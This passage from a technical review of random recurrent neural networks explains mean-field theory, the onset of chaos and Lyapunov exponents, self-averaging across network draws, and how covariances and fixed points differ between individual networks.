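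The solution at zero describes a second copy that follows the same path as the first, shifted slightly in time. The copies neither separate nor converge, so the exponent for their difference is zero. (In the stability test for c(τ), an infinitesimal term that enforces causality lifts this level just above zero, which is why the decaying solution passed.) The equation also recovers the threshold for silence. If every state is zero, the slope φ′ is 1 and W equals 1 − g² at every delay, so the exponent is g − 1, which is the edge of the eigenvalue disc minus the decay rate.

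This argument requires both copies to have the same weights, but it doesn't use the weights' particular values. Kadmon and Sompolinsky compared the resulting exponents with simulations of inhibitory units whose output is zero up to a threshold and rises linearly above it. The theoretical exponents were 0.126 at g = 2.2 and 0.232 at g = 3.0, and the simulated ones were 0.121 and 0.225.

### How the chaos grows with g

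Just above the threshold, where c(τ) ≈ (g − 1)/cosh((g − 1)τ/√3), Crisanti and Sompolinsky can solve the eigenvalue problem. The valley contains two levels, at −(g − 1)² and at 0, so

λ ≈ (g − 1)²/2

Like the fluctuations, the exponent shrinks smoothly to zero as g falls to 1, but faster. At g = 1.1, the correlations fade over about 17 units of time, while a small difference between two copies takes about 200 units to grow by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). The activity therefore stops resembling its own past long before a tiny error in the starting state spoils a forecast. For A and B, at g = 1.5, the formula gives an exponent of 0.125. This figure is rough, because that far from the threshold the matching formula for c₀ gives 0.5, while the full equation gives about 0.75.

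When g is very large, the exponent grows only logarithmically, as about 1.43 ln g, and the correlation time levels off at around 2.8. Stronger coupling then still makes nearby states separate faster, but it no longer shortens the time over which the activity stays correlated with itself.

Yadav and colleagues show that the exponent λ is also distinct from a unit's predictability. With some output functions, such as the error function, a unit's exact past determines its future in the large-N limit. For these functions, they define a rate α at which the information needed for a forecast moves into ever finer temporal detail. Near the threshold, α is about (g − 1)/√3, which at g = 1.1 is 0.058, more than ten times λ. They found α larger than λ for all the smoothed output functions and coupling strengths they examined, but could prove it only close to the threshold and for smooth odd functions.

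They also simulated a chaotic network of 10,000 units at g = 1.5 with the error function, and forecast one unit from its own past for a limited time. This is consistent with a positive exponent, because the exponent describes what happens after the network's state is disturbed, while the forecast concerns an undisturbed trajectory. Blurring tanh very slightly, by averaging it over a narrow bell curve, is enough to make the mean-field process predictable in this sense, and the network remains chaotic.

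The largest exponent describes only the fastest-growing difference. A network of N units has N exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated all of them in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* and found that their distribution does not change with network size. Doubling N therefore doubles the number of unstable directions, a property physicists call extensive chaos. They too found that the attractor's dimension is far below N. The dimension increases with g near the threshold but decreases again at much larger g, because fewer directions remain unstable.

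### Noise from outside delays chaos

If every unit also receives white noise, whose values at different moments are unrelated, the network can no longer be silent. It is chaotic if two copies with the same weights and noise drift apart. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* describes earlier work in which white noise suppressed chaos and moved its onset to stronger coupling.

The two-copy argument shows how this is possible. White noise gives c(τ) a sharp corner at zero delay, so its derivative jumps there and no longer solves the eigenvalue equation. The equation therefore need not have an eigenvalue at zero, or any below it.

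Noise also separates two thresholds that coincide without it: the coupling strength at which the network becomes unstable at a given instant, and the higher one at which it becomes chaotic. If the network is frozen at one instant, the circular law, applied with each unit's current slope, gives eigenvalues that fill a disc of radius g√⟨φ′²⟩. The disc's edge passes 1 exactly when the floor of the valley, W(0) = 1 − g²⟨φ′²⟩, drops below zero. The lowest level always lies above the floor, so for a range of coupling strengths the floor is negative and the lowest level is positive. In that range, some differences between the two copies are growing at any given moment, but the directions of growth change with the states, and the copies converge over a long time.

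The 2026 paper extends this to noise that persists for a while before changing. Near the onset of chaos, weak noise limits how slow the fluctuations can become, and the longest correlation time is inversely proportional to the square root of the noise strength. If each unit instead receives a constant random input, the thresholds for local instability and chaos coincide again, and the correlation time grows without limit at the transition. With the weights fixed, the strength of the noise therefore changes where chaos begins, and its persistence changes the gap between the two thresholds.

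In a network of spiking neurons, the spikes themselves act as noise. Kadmon and Sompolinsky found that this noise makes the otherwise sharp transition to chaos gradual, and that the transition sharpens as the synapses become slower relative to the firing rate.

### The slope of the output function

The condition g²⟨φ′²⟩ = 1 also gives the onset of chaos for networks that rest at a fixed point other than silence. In Kadmon and Sompolinsky's inhibitory network, a unit's slope φ′ is 0 below its firing threshold and 1 above it. At the onset of chaos, half the units are above their firing threshold, so ⟨φ′²⟩ is ½ and the critical g is √2 (about 1.41).

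They then let the output rise as a power ν of the distance above the firing threshold. When ν is ½ or less, as with a square root, units barely above the threshold respond so steeply that ⟨φ′²⟩ is infinite. The fixed point is then unstable at any g, and simulated networks of 5,000 units with such functions kept fluctuating at small g. In a finite network, the fixed point can remain stable at very weak coupling because none of the units happens to lie close enough to the threshold.

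The symmetry of tanh affects how quickly chaos strengthens as g rises above its critical value. In the 1988 model, flipping the sign of every state turns one solution into another. Models whose neurons have only positive firing rates lack this symmetry, and Kadmon and Sompolinsky found that the exponent then grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold rather than to its square. They regard this as the generic case for biological networks. Harish and Hansel found a matching difference in the correlation time, which rises tenfold in their model and a hundredfold in the tanh model when g comes a hundred times closer to its critical value.

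With tanh, chaos appears at the coupling strength where silence becomes unstable, and noise can only postpone it. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, found a way to make it appear earlier. The output function is

φ(x) = tanh x + a tanh³x

Its slope at zero is 1 for every a, so silence still becomes unstable at g = 1. When a is below 1/3, the slope is greatest at zero, so activity lowers the average slope and weakens the effective coupling. Chaos therefore sets in gradually as g rises above 1. When a is above 1/3, the slope at zero is a local minimum, so moderate activity strengthens the effective coupling. Activity can then sustain itself at a value of g too low for it to grow from near silence.

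For a = 1, the chaotic state exists from g ≈ 0.866 upwards, and the silent state is also stable between that value and g = 1. The Lyapunov exponent is already well above zero where chaos first appears. Pazó showed that the two states coexist in a network of 4,000 units at g = 0.92 by shrinking the states of all units in the chaotic network at one moment and then letting it continue. The chaos returned if the variance was slightly above 22.9 per cent of its previous value, and the network fell silent if it was slightly below.

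Changing *a* therefore changes whether chaos begins gradually or abruptly. But in the range where both states are possible, whether a given network is active depends on the state in which it starts and is not determined by any statistical parameter of the weights.

### Several populations, and weights with a bias

In a network with several populations, let g_kl be the coupling strength from population l to population k. Kadmon and Sompolinsky showed that chaos begins when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries g_kl²⟨φ′_l²⟩ reaches 1. In one of their examples, adding an excitatory population to the inhibitory one lowered the overall coupling strength at which chaos begins from 1.41 to 1.21, and simulations with 3,500 units in each population confirmed the shift.

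The average weights affect this condition only through the fixed point at which one evaluates the slopes. They directly affect the network's stability to disturbances that push all the units of a population the same way. If the network is unstable to those disturbances, its activity may grow without bound, settle at a different fixed point or begin to oscillate in unison.

In *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks*, Martorell, Calvo and colleagues (2025) studied the average weight in a single population. They gave each weight a mean of m/N and kept the variance at g²/N. With N = 1,000, g = 4 and m = 4.8, the mean weight is 0.0048 and a typical weight is about 0.13 in size, so the mean would be hard to see in any one connection. But its effect adds up over a thousand inputs, while the random parts largely cancel. The mean adds a single eigenvalue at m,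 which lies outside the disc if m is larger than g.

If g and m are both below 1, the network is silent. With g = 4, raising m changes the activity as follows:

| m | Average over all units | Activity of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Zero | Chaotic, around zero |
| 4.8 | Not zero | Chaotic, around a value of its own |
| 6.4 | Not zero | Constant, at a value of its own |

The average becomes nonzero when m⟨φ′⟩ reaches 1, because a uniform shift in activity can then maintain itself. As m rises further, the shared input pushes more units onto the flat parts of tanh, until g²⟨φ′²⟩ falls to 1 and the chaos stops. Raising the mean of the weights can thus end the chaos without changing their spread.

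In the middle row, a unit's long-time average depends on its incoming weights and differs from the ensemble average. Martorell and colleagues call this ergodicity breaking. They simulated 100 networks of 2,000 units, and the spread of the units' long-time averages agreed with the mean-field prediction. The theory predicts the distribution of these averages but not the average of any particular unit. Kadmon and Sompolinsky had already noted that units generally differ in this way in networks without the symmetry of tanh.

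Martorell and colleagues also found that the largest Lyapunov exponent varied substantially among 50 networks in the middle regime, and they attribute this to ergodicity breaking as well. That inference is less secure, because two large networks can contain the same mixture of differing units, in which case the mixture would not give them different exponents. The measurements come from networks of 2,000 units, so part of the variation may be an effect of their size.

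## Self-averaging and why one network can stand for the ensemble

If those exponents differed between networks only because 2,000 units are too few, the differences should shrink as the networks grow, as they do for any self-averaging quantity. The theory doesn't use network A's weights, so its c(τ) describes that network only because c(τ) is self-averaging.

### How small the variation must be

Let O be something measurable in a network, such as the product x_i(t)x_i(t+τ) averaged over all N units. Write O(J) for its value in the network with weights J, averaged over that network's possible starting states and any external noise. Write Ō for the average of O(J) over all draws. Helias and Dahmen call O self-averaging if

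⟨(O(J) − Ō)²⟩_J ≪ ε

The brackets denote an average over draws, and ε is a bound chosen in advance, for example from the accuracy of an experiment. Whether O counts as self-averaging therefore depends on N and on how precise an answer one needs. In the large-N limit, one can impose the stronger condition that the variance goes to zero.

The ensemble average Ō alone does not establish that O is close to Ō in a single network. If O were 0 in half of all networks and 2 in the other half, Ō would be 1, but no network would have that value. The averaged generating functional gives only Ō, so the variance of O across networks needs a second calculation.

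### Averaging two copies that share their weights

The square of O(J) is a product of two measurements on the same network. Its average over draws follows from

Z₂[j, j′] = ⟨Z[j](J) Z[j′](J)⟩_J

If Z₂ splits into the product ⟨Z[j](J)⟩_J ⟨Z[j′](J)⟩_J, the average of O(J)² equals Ō² and the variance is zero. We therefore need to check whether two copies with the same weights become statistically independent after averaging over those weights.

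Each weight J_ik now appears twice. With y_ik = ∫ x̃_i(t) φ(x_k(t)) dt as before, and a superscript for the copy, it contributes exp(−J_ik(y_ik¹ + y_ik²)), whose average is exp(g²(y_ik¹ + y_ik²)²/2N). Expanding the square gives one factor for each copy, the same as in the calculation for a single network, and a cross factor exp(g² y_ik¹ y_ik²/N). Together the cross factors for all pairs of units add this to the exponent:

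∫∫ [Σ_i x̃_i¹(s) x̃_i²(t)] T(s,t) ds dt, with T(s,t) = (g²/N) Σ_k φ(x_k¹(s)) φ(x_k²(t))

T measures how similar the outputs of the two copies are. The saddle-point approximation replaces it with its mean, T*(s,t) = g²⟨φ(x¹(s)) φ(x²(t))⟩, and Z₂ factorizes if T* is zero.

Zero is a consistent value of T*. If T* is zero, the noises that drive the two copies are uncorrelated, so the copies' states are independent. The average of the product of their tanh(x) values is then the product of the averages, and each average is zero because tanh is odd and x is distributed symmetrically about zero. T* = Q* is also consistent, because two copies that start in the same state stay together.

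In a chaotic network, this second solution is unstable to any difference in the starting states, however small, as the Lyapunov exponent calculation showed. The solution T* = 0 is stable to small disturbances, because a weak correlation between the copies dies out if g²⟨φ′⟩² is below 1, and at g = 1.5 it is about 0.97. For two runs of A from unrelated starting states, Z₂ therefore factorizes to leading order in N, and the variance vanishes as N → ∞.

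Population averages self-average under a weaker condition than this. At the saddle point, Z₂ describes N independent pairs, each consisting of one unit and its twin in the other copy. Let O be an average over units, O = (1/N) Σ_i f(x_i). Its square contains N² products. N of these combine a unit with its own twin, and the rest combine two different units, which are independent. Correlations between twins can therefore add only a term of order 1/N to the variance. This holds even in networks with biased weights, where each unit fluctuates around its own value and T* is not zero. The population average still converges as N grows, although the long-time average of unit 17 does not.

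### The size of the error

van Meegen, Kühn and Helias (2021), in *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, calculated the variance for one population average, the mean squared output q = (1/N) Σ_i φ(x_i)². If the fluctuations are slow compared with the response time of a single unit, then

variance of q = (⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²) / [N(1 − G)²], with G = g²(⟨φ″φ⟩ + ⟨φ′φ′⟩)

The numerator divided by N is the ordinary sampling error from averaging N independent values of φ². The factor (1 − G)² comes from feedback. If the outputs happen to be slightly larger than predicted, every unit receives stronger noise, which makes the outputs larger still. G is the fraction of a small excess that returns after one trip around this loop, so an excess of 1 grows to 1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G).

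Inserting tanh and the self-consistent value of c₀ gives these figures for networks of 1,000 units:

| g | Predicted q | G | Standard deviation of q | Relative to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.84 | 0.022 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.343 | 0.53 | 0.020 | 6% |
| 2.0 | 0.513 | 0.37 | 0.017 | 3% |

Networks A and B are in the middle row. At a given moment, q might be 0.36 in A and 0.33 in B, and neither value would be unusual. Feedback accounts for about half of that spread, since sampling error alone would give 0.009. The error shrinks as 1/√N, so a network of 100,000 units at the same g would match the prediction to about 0.6 per cent.

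These figures describe q at a single moment. In any one network q also fluctuates over time, and averaging over a long run of A would remove the error from those fluctuations.

van Meegen and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of ten draws, using the error function as the output function, and found very good agreement over a middle range of g. Close to g = 1 it fails because finite networks can fall into periodic activity there. At large g the fluctuations become too fast for the approximation.

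Their method also gives the probability of a large error, which falls exponentially with N. For any θ above the predicted value of q, the probability that q exceeds θ is roughly e^(−N·I(θ)), where I is called the rate function. In their simulations the tails of the distribution were Gaussian. If the same holds for tanh at g = 1.5, the chance that q exceeds its predicted value by 0.1 is about e^(−13), or two in a million, for 1,000 units, and about e^(−52) for 4,000. Exceptions to "almost every network" exist at every size, but they quickly become too rare to meet by chance as N grows.

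### When the denominator approaches zero

A network close to the transition represents the ensemble poorly unless it is very large. As g falls towards 1, G rises towards 1 and the denominator shrinks. For tanh the numerator shrinks too, so the standard deviation hardly changes between the first two rows of the table. But q also shrinks, so the relative error grows. At g = 1.1, a network needs about 18,000 units to reach the 6 per cent accuracy that A and B have with 1,000.

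Van Meegen and colleagues found a more serious failure for output functions that become steeper away from zero, such as tan(x) cut off at −1 and 1. The denominator then reaches zero at a value of g below 1, where silence is still stable. As in Pazó's networks, silence and self-sustained activity are both possible in this range. In a network of 750 units at g = 0.95, fluctuations switched the activity from one state to the other, so no single value of q describes such a network over time, let alone all the draws.

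### Other kinds of averaging

Self-averaging concerns an average over units. It is easily confused with ergodicity, which here means that the average of one unit over a long time equals the ensemble average. In nuclear physics, the average runs along a spectrum instead. Self-averaging and ergodicity differ in the network with g = 4 and a strong bias in its weights, m = 6.4. Each unit stays at its own constant value, so averaging one unit over a longer time gives no more information about the ensemble, but averaging over all 2,000 units does.

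The annealed approximation redraws a network's connections repeatedly while the network runs. In *How connection probability shapes fluctuations of neural population dynamics*, Greven, Ranft and Schwalger (2024) redrew them at every spike in a model of inhibitory neurons. Their annealed model captured the fluctuations of the population's firing rate well, although it neglects the correlations over time that fixed wiring creates.

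In the 1988 model, those correlations are the main subject. They exist because each weight stays the same from one moment to the next. If one redrew the weights at every step, the input would have no memory, and the slow fluctuations described by c(τ) would disappear. (Confusingly, Samuelides and Cessac use "annealed" for a result averaged over the weights, with no redrawing.)

Some ensemble averages are correct but describe almost no network, because a few rare draws dominate them. This happens with quantities that depend exponentially on N. For example, the exponential of 0.1·N·q is not self-averaging, even though q is. At g = 1.5, again assuming that q has a Gaussian distribution, the ensemble average of this exponential is about 7 times its value in a typical draw with 1,000 units, and about 200 million times the typical value with 10,000 units. In both cases, most of the average comes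 from networks whose q is about 0.04 above its typical value, which is six standard deviations in the larger network.

Averaging the parameters of many systems and running the result is different from running each system and averaging what they do. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed that averaging parameters can go badly wrong. They studied a neuron from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of cells that controls the stomach. Such cells differ a great deal from animal to animal, and in 22 preparations of one identified neuron, the peak conductances of three potassium currents (how readily the membrane lets each current through) varied three- to fourfold.

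Golowasch and colleagues built 2,000 model neurons with five conductances chosen at random, and 164 of them fired bursts of exactly one spike. A neuron built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. They also sampled 500 models within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent of them fired one spike per burst.

A second spike in a burst requires both a large sodium conductance, to start it, and a large delayed-rectifier potassium conductance, to reset the cell beforehand. One-spike bursters lack at least one of the two, so they fill an L-shaped region on a plot of one conductance against the other. The average of points along both arms lies outside that region. Separate plots of each conductance did not reveal this problem, since neither conductance fell into two groups. Averaging worked for neurons with two or more spikes per burst, whose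 conductances do not lie in an L-shaped region.

Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, notes that the averaged model was unlike any of the individuals used to make it. Averaging results from a mixed population can also produce a pattern that no individual shows. In Marder's example, some people in a brain-imaging study activate one area and the rest activate another, so the average shows two active areas although nobody activates both.

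Averaging the parameters of random networks fails even more completely. The mean of every weight is zero, so the average network has no connections and is silent at any g. Averaging the weights of just three networks, A, B and the untrained version of C, connection by connection, gives a network with coupling strength 1.5/√3, or about 0.87. This network almost certainly falls silent, although networks like the original three are usually chaotic.

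When the mean weight is not zero, the error from averaging the connections is harder to spot, because the mean firing rates can still be correct. Greven and colleagues replaced every connection in their spiking network with the average connection. The mean firing rates stayed the same, but the variance of the population's rate was more than ten times too large. Strengthening the stimulus increased this variance in the averaged network but slightly reduced it in the network with its actual wiring.

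Dynamic mean-field theory avoids this mistake because it averages the generating functional, which already describes how each network behaves with its own weights.

### What mathematicians have proved

The two-copy argument relies on the saddle-point approximation and is not a proof. In their 2006 review, Samuelides and Cessac collect rigorous results based on large deviations theory, the mathematics of exponentially rare events. The central object is the empirical measure, the distribution of trajectories over the N units of one network. The probability that this measure differs from the mean-field solution by any fixed amount falls exponentially as N grows.

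The first of two further results is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means statistical independence and is unrelated to Lyapunov exponents. As the network grows, any fixed number of units become independent of one another, each with the mean-field distribution. This holds only after averaging over the weights. Samuelides and Cessac stress that the result implies nothing precise about a single large network. Their proof does not carry over to one because the units are no longer interchangeable once the weights are fixed.

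The other result does concern single networks. Because the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with network size, the sum of these probabilities over all sizes is finite. In almost every sequence of randomly drawn networks of increasing size, the deviation therefore occurs only a finite number of times. So the average over units of any bounded, continuous function of a unit's trajectory converges to its mean-field value with probability 1, which is the strongest form of self-averaging.

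The theorems assume discrete time steps, a finite duration, independent weights, and some external noise, however weak, in every unit. The weights need not be Gaussian, but very large ones must be about as rare as they would be in a Gaussian distribution. That condition rules out purely excitatory populations, because if positive weights have both a mean and a variance of order 1/N, a few of them must be very large.

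Strictly, these theorems do not cover A, which runs in continuous time, without noise and without a time limit. Samuelides and Cessac also warn that the order of the limits can matter, because letting the network grow first and then waiting a long time need not give the same result as waiting a long time in a network of fixed size. The two can differ, for example, when finite networks near g = 1 have periodic activity. In simulations, though, the long-time predictions were already informative for networks of a few hundred neurons.

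Van Meegen and colleagues used physicists' methods to derive a rate function for a much wider class of models, with arbitrary output functions and several populations. For one spin-glass model, it agrees with the function that Ben Arous and Guionnet established rigorously in 1995.

Self-averaging in one model does not guarantee it in another. Eckmann, Moses and colleagues (2010), in *Leaders of neuronal cultures in a quorum percolation model*, studied random graphs in which a neuron switches on once enough of its inputs are on, and then stays on. Earlier work had established self-averaging for a related model in which neurons could also switch off. Eckmann and colleagues therefore tested for self-averaging in simulations of 500,000 neurons and found negligible differences between graphs.

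### What one large random network shows

Self-averaging also makes it possible to run the theory backwards, from the activity of one network to the ensemble it came from. The one-unit equation implies a relation between two power spectra, which show how the strength of a signal is distributed over frequencies f:

S_{dx/dt + x}(f) = 2D + g² S_{φ(x)}(f)

Here D is the strength of the external noise, and both spectra are averages over units. Van Meegen and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 units and recovered g and D by fitting this relation, without using the weights. If a network has two populations with nearly the same output spectra, the fit determines only the total strength of the input to each population, not how much each population contributes to it.

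A single large network with independent, unbiased weights shows the ensemble value of at least the following quantities, apart from the last, which belongs to a different model:

- The autocorrelation c(τ), averaged over units, as in Helias and Dahmen's simulation at g = 2.
- The average over units of any bounded, continuous function of a unit's trajectory, such as its squared output. Samuelides and Cessac give the proof, for finite times and with noise.
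- The size of the fluctuations in q and the power spectrum averaged over units, which van Meegen and colleagues tested in simulations.
- The rate at which two copies separate. Helias and Dahmen ran a pair of 5,000-unit networks with the same weights and the same weak noise, and repeatedly reset one to a state close to the other. The distance grew in nearly the same way each time, although the initial displacement was random.
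- The radius of the disc that the eigenvalues of the weight matrix fill, as in Harish and Hansel's numerical check.
- The fraction of neurons that have fired at each time in a large random graph, according to the simulations by Eckmann and colleagues.

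## What differs from one random network to the next

Networks A and B have nearly the same values for all of these quantities that apply to their model, but no recording of A would match a recording of B unit by unit. The mean-field equations do not determine any property that involves a specific unit or a particular direction in the space of activity. In A, these include the path it follows from a given starting state, the positions of its fixed points, which pairs of units rise and fall together, the directions along which its activity varies most, and the effect of perturbing unit 17. Even the coupling strength at which the silent state becomes unstable differs slightly between A and B.

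The most obvious difference between networks is the path their activity takes. Changing one weight of A in the eighth decimal place has no visible effect on c(τ), but the resulting difference in activity grows at a rate set by the Lyapunov exponent. At g = 1.5, where the exponent is roughly 0.125, the altered network's activity becomes unrelated to the original's within about 200 units of time. Predicting A's activity at time 300 therefore requires knowing the starting state and all 999,000 weights to more than eight decimal places.

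### A threshold for each matrix

The circular law puts the edge of the eigenvalue disc at g in the large-N limit. For a single finite matrix, write J = gJ₀, so that J₀ holds A's pattern of connections at g = 1. The eigenvalues of J are g times those of J₀, so silence is stable against small disturbances exactly when

g × max Re(μ) < 1

where the maximum runs over all the eigenvalues μ of J₀. If the largest real part is 0.98, silence becomes unstable at g ≈ 1.02. If it is 1.03, this happens at g ≈ 0.97. N and g do not determine the largest real part, but a computer can quickly find it from the weights.

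Wainrib and García del Molino (2013), in *Optimal system size for complex dynamics in random neural networks near criticality*, found that some draws produce active networks even when g is just below 1, although an infinite network would be silent. They drew 50,000 matrices for each network size and each of several values of g from 0.95 to 1, and used the largest Lyapunov exponent to determine whether each network settled at a fixed point, repeated a cycle or became chaotic. When g was close enough to 1, the share of active networks rose with size before falling towards zero. The closer g was to 1, the higher the peak and the larger the size at which it occurred.

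A larger matrix has more eigenvalues that could cross the line at 1, but they also stay closer to the disc. The first effect is stronger in small networks and the second in large ones, so the probability that silence is unstable rises with network size and then falls. For matrices with complex entries, Wainrib and García del Molino proved that the size at which this probability peaks grows without limit as g approaches 1 from below, and that the peak probability approaches 1. For real matrices such as A's, they found the same rise and fall numerically.

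### Between silence and chaos

In a finite network, chaos may begin at a much stronger coupling than the one at which silence becomes unstable. Engelken and colleagues searched for the onset of chaos in 100 draws at each of several sizes. The median was about g = 4 for networks of 50 units and about 1.1 for networks of 10,000, and in many small networks they found no chaotic regime at all. They report that the median's excess over 1 and the spread between draws both shrink as 1/√N. (The fall in the excess from 3 to 0.1 is about twice as large as that rule implies, so it can only be approximate.)

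Applying the rule to the figure for 10,000 units suggests that chaos typically begins at about g = 1.3 in networks of 1,000 units, although Engelken and colleagues show one network of that size that is already chaotic at g = 1.2. A and B are therefore probably chaotic at g = 1.5, but confirming this would require checking each one.

The largest exponent also varied widely among small networks at g = 2, 5 and 10, but this variation disappeared as the networks grew. These networks had unbiased weights, so the result does not establish why the exponents differed in the biased networks that Martorell and colleagues studied.

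Between silence and chaos, a network can pass through simpler kinds of activity. Which comes first depends on the eigenvalue that crosses the stability boundary:

- If the eigenvalue is real and positive, silence typically gives way to a pair of opposite, nonzero fixed points, in what mathematicians call a pitchfork bifurcation.
- If it belongs to a complex pair, the network begins to oscillate, in a Hopf bifurcation.
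- In a network that updates in discrete steps, a negative eigenvalue can make the activity alternate between two states, in a flip bifurcation.

Doyon, Cessac and colleagues (1992), in *Destabilization and Route to Chaos in Neural Networks with Random Connectivity*, followed small, sparsely connected networks through these changes. Whichever of the three came first, the networks then reached chaos by a quasi-periodic route. Quasi-periodic activity combines rhythms whose periods have no common multiple, so it never repeats exactly, but nearby states do not separate exponentially. Doyon and colleagues judged that their results agreed with the theory of infinite networks even at small sizes, though the figures for 50 units from Engelken and colleagues suggest weaker agreement.

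Many small networks stay periodic and never become chaotic. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), random networks of 20 units at g = 1.8 often settled into stable cycles, and the paper's chaotic example had 100 units. Wainrib and García del Molino likewise found that the larger an active network is, the more likely its activity is to be chaotic rather than periodic.

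Network size can even determine whether there is a threshold for chaos. Keup, Kühn and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Chaotic Dimensionality Expansion by Recurrent Networks*, studied binary units, which have only two states. In their mean-field calculation, an infinitely large binary network is chaotic at every coupling strength, but their simulated networks also had regular regimes. The smallest possible disturbance is flipping one unit, which is not infinitesimal in a finite network. According to their equation, two copies of a network move apart only until they reach a certain average distance. If a single flip already puts them farther apart than that, the difference shrinks.

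### Fixed points as landmarks

At a fixed point of A, the equation x_i = Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j) holds for all 1,000 units. The silent state, x = 0, is a solution for every draw of the weights. Because tanh is odd, any other solutions come in pairs, x and −x, and their positions depend on all the weights.

Theory can predict roughly how many fixed points a network has. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) defines a network's complexity as the rate at which the number of fixed points grows exponentially with N once the dynamics are chaotic. The rate is lower if J_ij and J_ji are positively correlated and higher if they are negatively correlated. But even a small difference in the rate changes the number considerably. If the rates in two networks of 1,000 units differed by 0.001, one network would have about 2.7 times as many fixed points as the other.

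Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (*Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, 2025) calculated how many fixed points there are and where they typically lie. They write that fixed points structure the dynamics of low-dimensional systems, but that in high-dimensional systems even their location is unknown. An earlier version of the work, *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch and Keup, 2022), reports that the fixed points and the trajectory lie at different distances from the origin. The trajectory still passes close enough to nearby fixed points for them to partly attract it.

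An unstable fixed point can still attract, because it may repel along only a few directions. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide describes a chaotic network of units with zero output below a threshold and linear output above it. The network has exponentially many fixed points, all of them saddles that repel along a small fraction of directions and attract along the rest.

*On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) adds that, in a random network where inhibition dominates, the fixed points are strongly correlated and occupy a small region of the space. The paper uses this to explain why relatively few collective patterns can describe the chaotic activity.

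These results describe the kind of landscape a typical network moves through. A's own fixed points, unlike B's, could help explain why A's activity slowed or turned at a particular moment, but someone would have to find them numerically from A's weights.

### How strongly units vary together

The correlation between units 3 and 17 may be positive in A and negative in B. Averaging it over all draws gives almost zero, which describes hardly any actual pair. Dahmen, Grün and colleagues (2018), in *Two types of criticality in the brain*, therefore calculated how widely such values spread. They considered one pair of neurons across many draws of a network with linearized dynamics. Its covariance, the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means, has a mean of order 1/N and a standard deviation of order 1/√N. Relative to the variance of a single neuron, the standard deviation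 is

Δ = √( [1/(1 − R²)² − 1] / N )

where R is the radius of the eigenvalue disc of the linearized network. As R approaches 1, where the network becomes unstable, the covariances spread more widely.

Dahmen and colleagues then used the formula in reverse, to estimate R from Δ. From recordings of 155 neurons in the motor cortex of a macaque monkey, they obtained Δ = 0.15. If the local network has 10,000 neurons, this gives R ≈ 0.97, close to instability. The estimate doesn't require knowing which neurons are connected, but it assumes that the animal's network is like a typical random draw. In simulations, though, the formula still worked with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations and with connections that become rarer with distance.

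They also cite Wainrib and Touboul (2013) for the result that many patterns of activity coexist near the transition and make the network's responses topologically complex.

For the chaotic tanh network, the dimension that Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar calculated depends on the same kind of spread. If all units have equal variance and the root-mean-square correlation between different units is r, the participation ratio as a fraction of N is

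1 / [1 + (N − 1)r²]

The reported value of 12.6 per cent for the outputs at very strong coupling therefore corresponds to r ≈ 0.08 in a network of 1,000 units. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about a third of the half-million pairs have a correlation beyond ±0.08. This fraction would be nearly the same in two large random networks, but the pairs in it would match only by chance. The distribution does not show whether units 3 and 17 are one of these pairs, or whether their correlation is positive.

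### Putting the weights back in

Finding where A's pairs fall in the distribution requires using A's weights. In 2025 Shen and Hu proposed a formula that does this by replacing the nonlinear network with a linear one that has the same weights. Clark derived the formula in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2026), and Wakhloo derived it independently by another method.

Clark splits each unit's output into two parts: its average linear response to its input, and a remainder that contains everything nonlinear. The remainders of different units turn out to be almost uncorrelated, with covariances of order 1/N or less, while the covariances of the outputs are of order 1/√N. To a good approximation, the remainders therefore act as independent noise that drives a linear network. For the slowest fluctuations, the covariance matrix C is then

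C ≈ s M Mᵀ, with M = (I − βJ)⁻¹ = I + βJ + β²J² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, Mᵀ is the transpose of M, β is the average slope of the output function, and s is the strength of the slow part of the remainder. Mean-field theory gives β and s, which are the same for every large draw, and the rest comes from the network's own J.

The series shows how two units come to vary together. The term βJ contains the direct connections, β²J² contains the routes through one other unit, and so on. The entry of C for units 3 and 17 sums, over every unit in the network, how strongly fluctuations that begin in that unit reach both 3 and 17. The direct connection between them contributes only a small part of this sum. In the networks Clark simulated, gβ is 0.96, so the terms shrink slowly, and all the routes of 18 steps together typically contribute about half as much as a direct connection.

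Clark tested the formula on chaotic networks of 100 to 10,000 units at g = 2.5, with the error function as the output function and no external noise. As the networks grew, the error in the individual covariances fell approximately as 1/N^0.9, which is faster than the covariances themselves fell but slightly slower than the predicted 1/N. Clark attributes the difference from the prediction to gβ being close to 1, where the equivalent linear network would become unstable. Network A has a gβ of about 0.985 and only 1,000 units, so the formula would probably be less accurate for A than for Clark's larger networks.

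The derivation requires independent, identically distributed weights, as in A and B. All of C's weights are known too, but the derivation does not cover C because training may have correlated them. In simulations, Shen and Hu found that a formula of the same form still works for partly symmetric weights and for networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

A similar formula gives the response to pushing a particular unit. In the slow limit, the average effect on unit 3 of a small push to unit 17 is β times the entry of M in row 3 and column 17, where the average is over the moments at which the push could arrive. On any single run of a chaotic network, the effect grows exponentially while it is small, and its course depends on the state of the network when the push arrives. Clark has to assume that the average response nevertheless fades with time. So the weights can be used to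 find the average effect of pushing unit 17, but finding the effect on one occasion requires running the network twice, with and without the push.

### Directions of activity in finite networks

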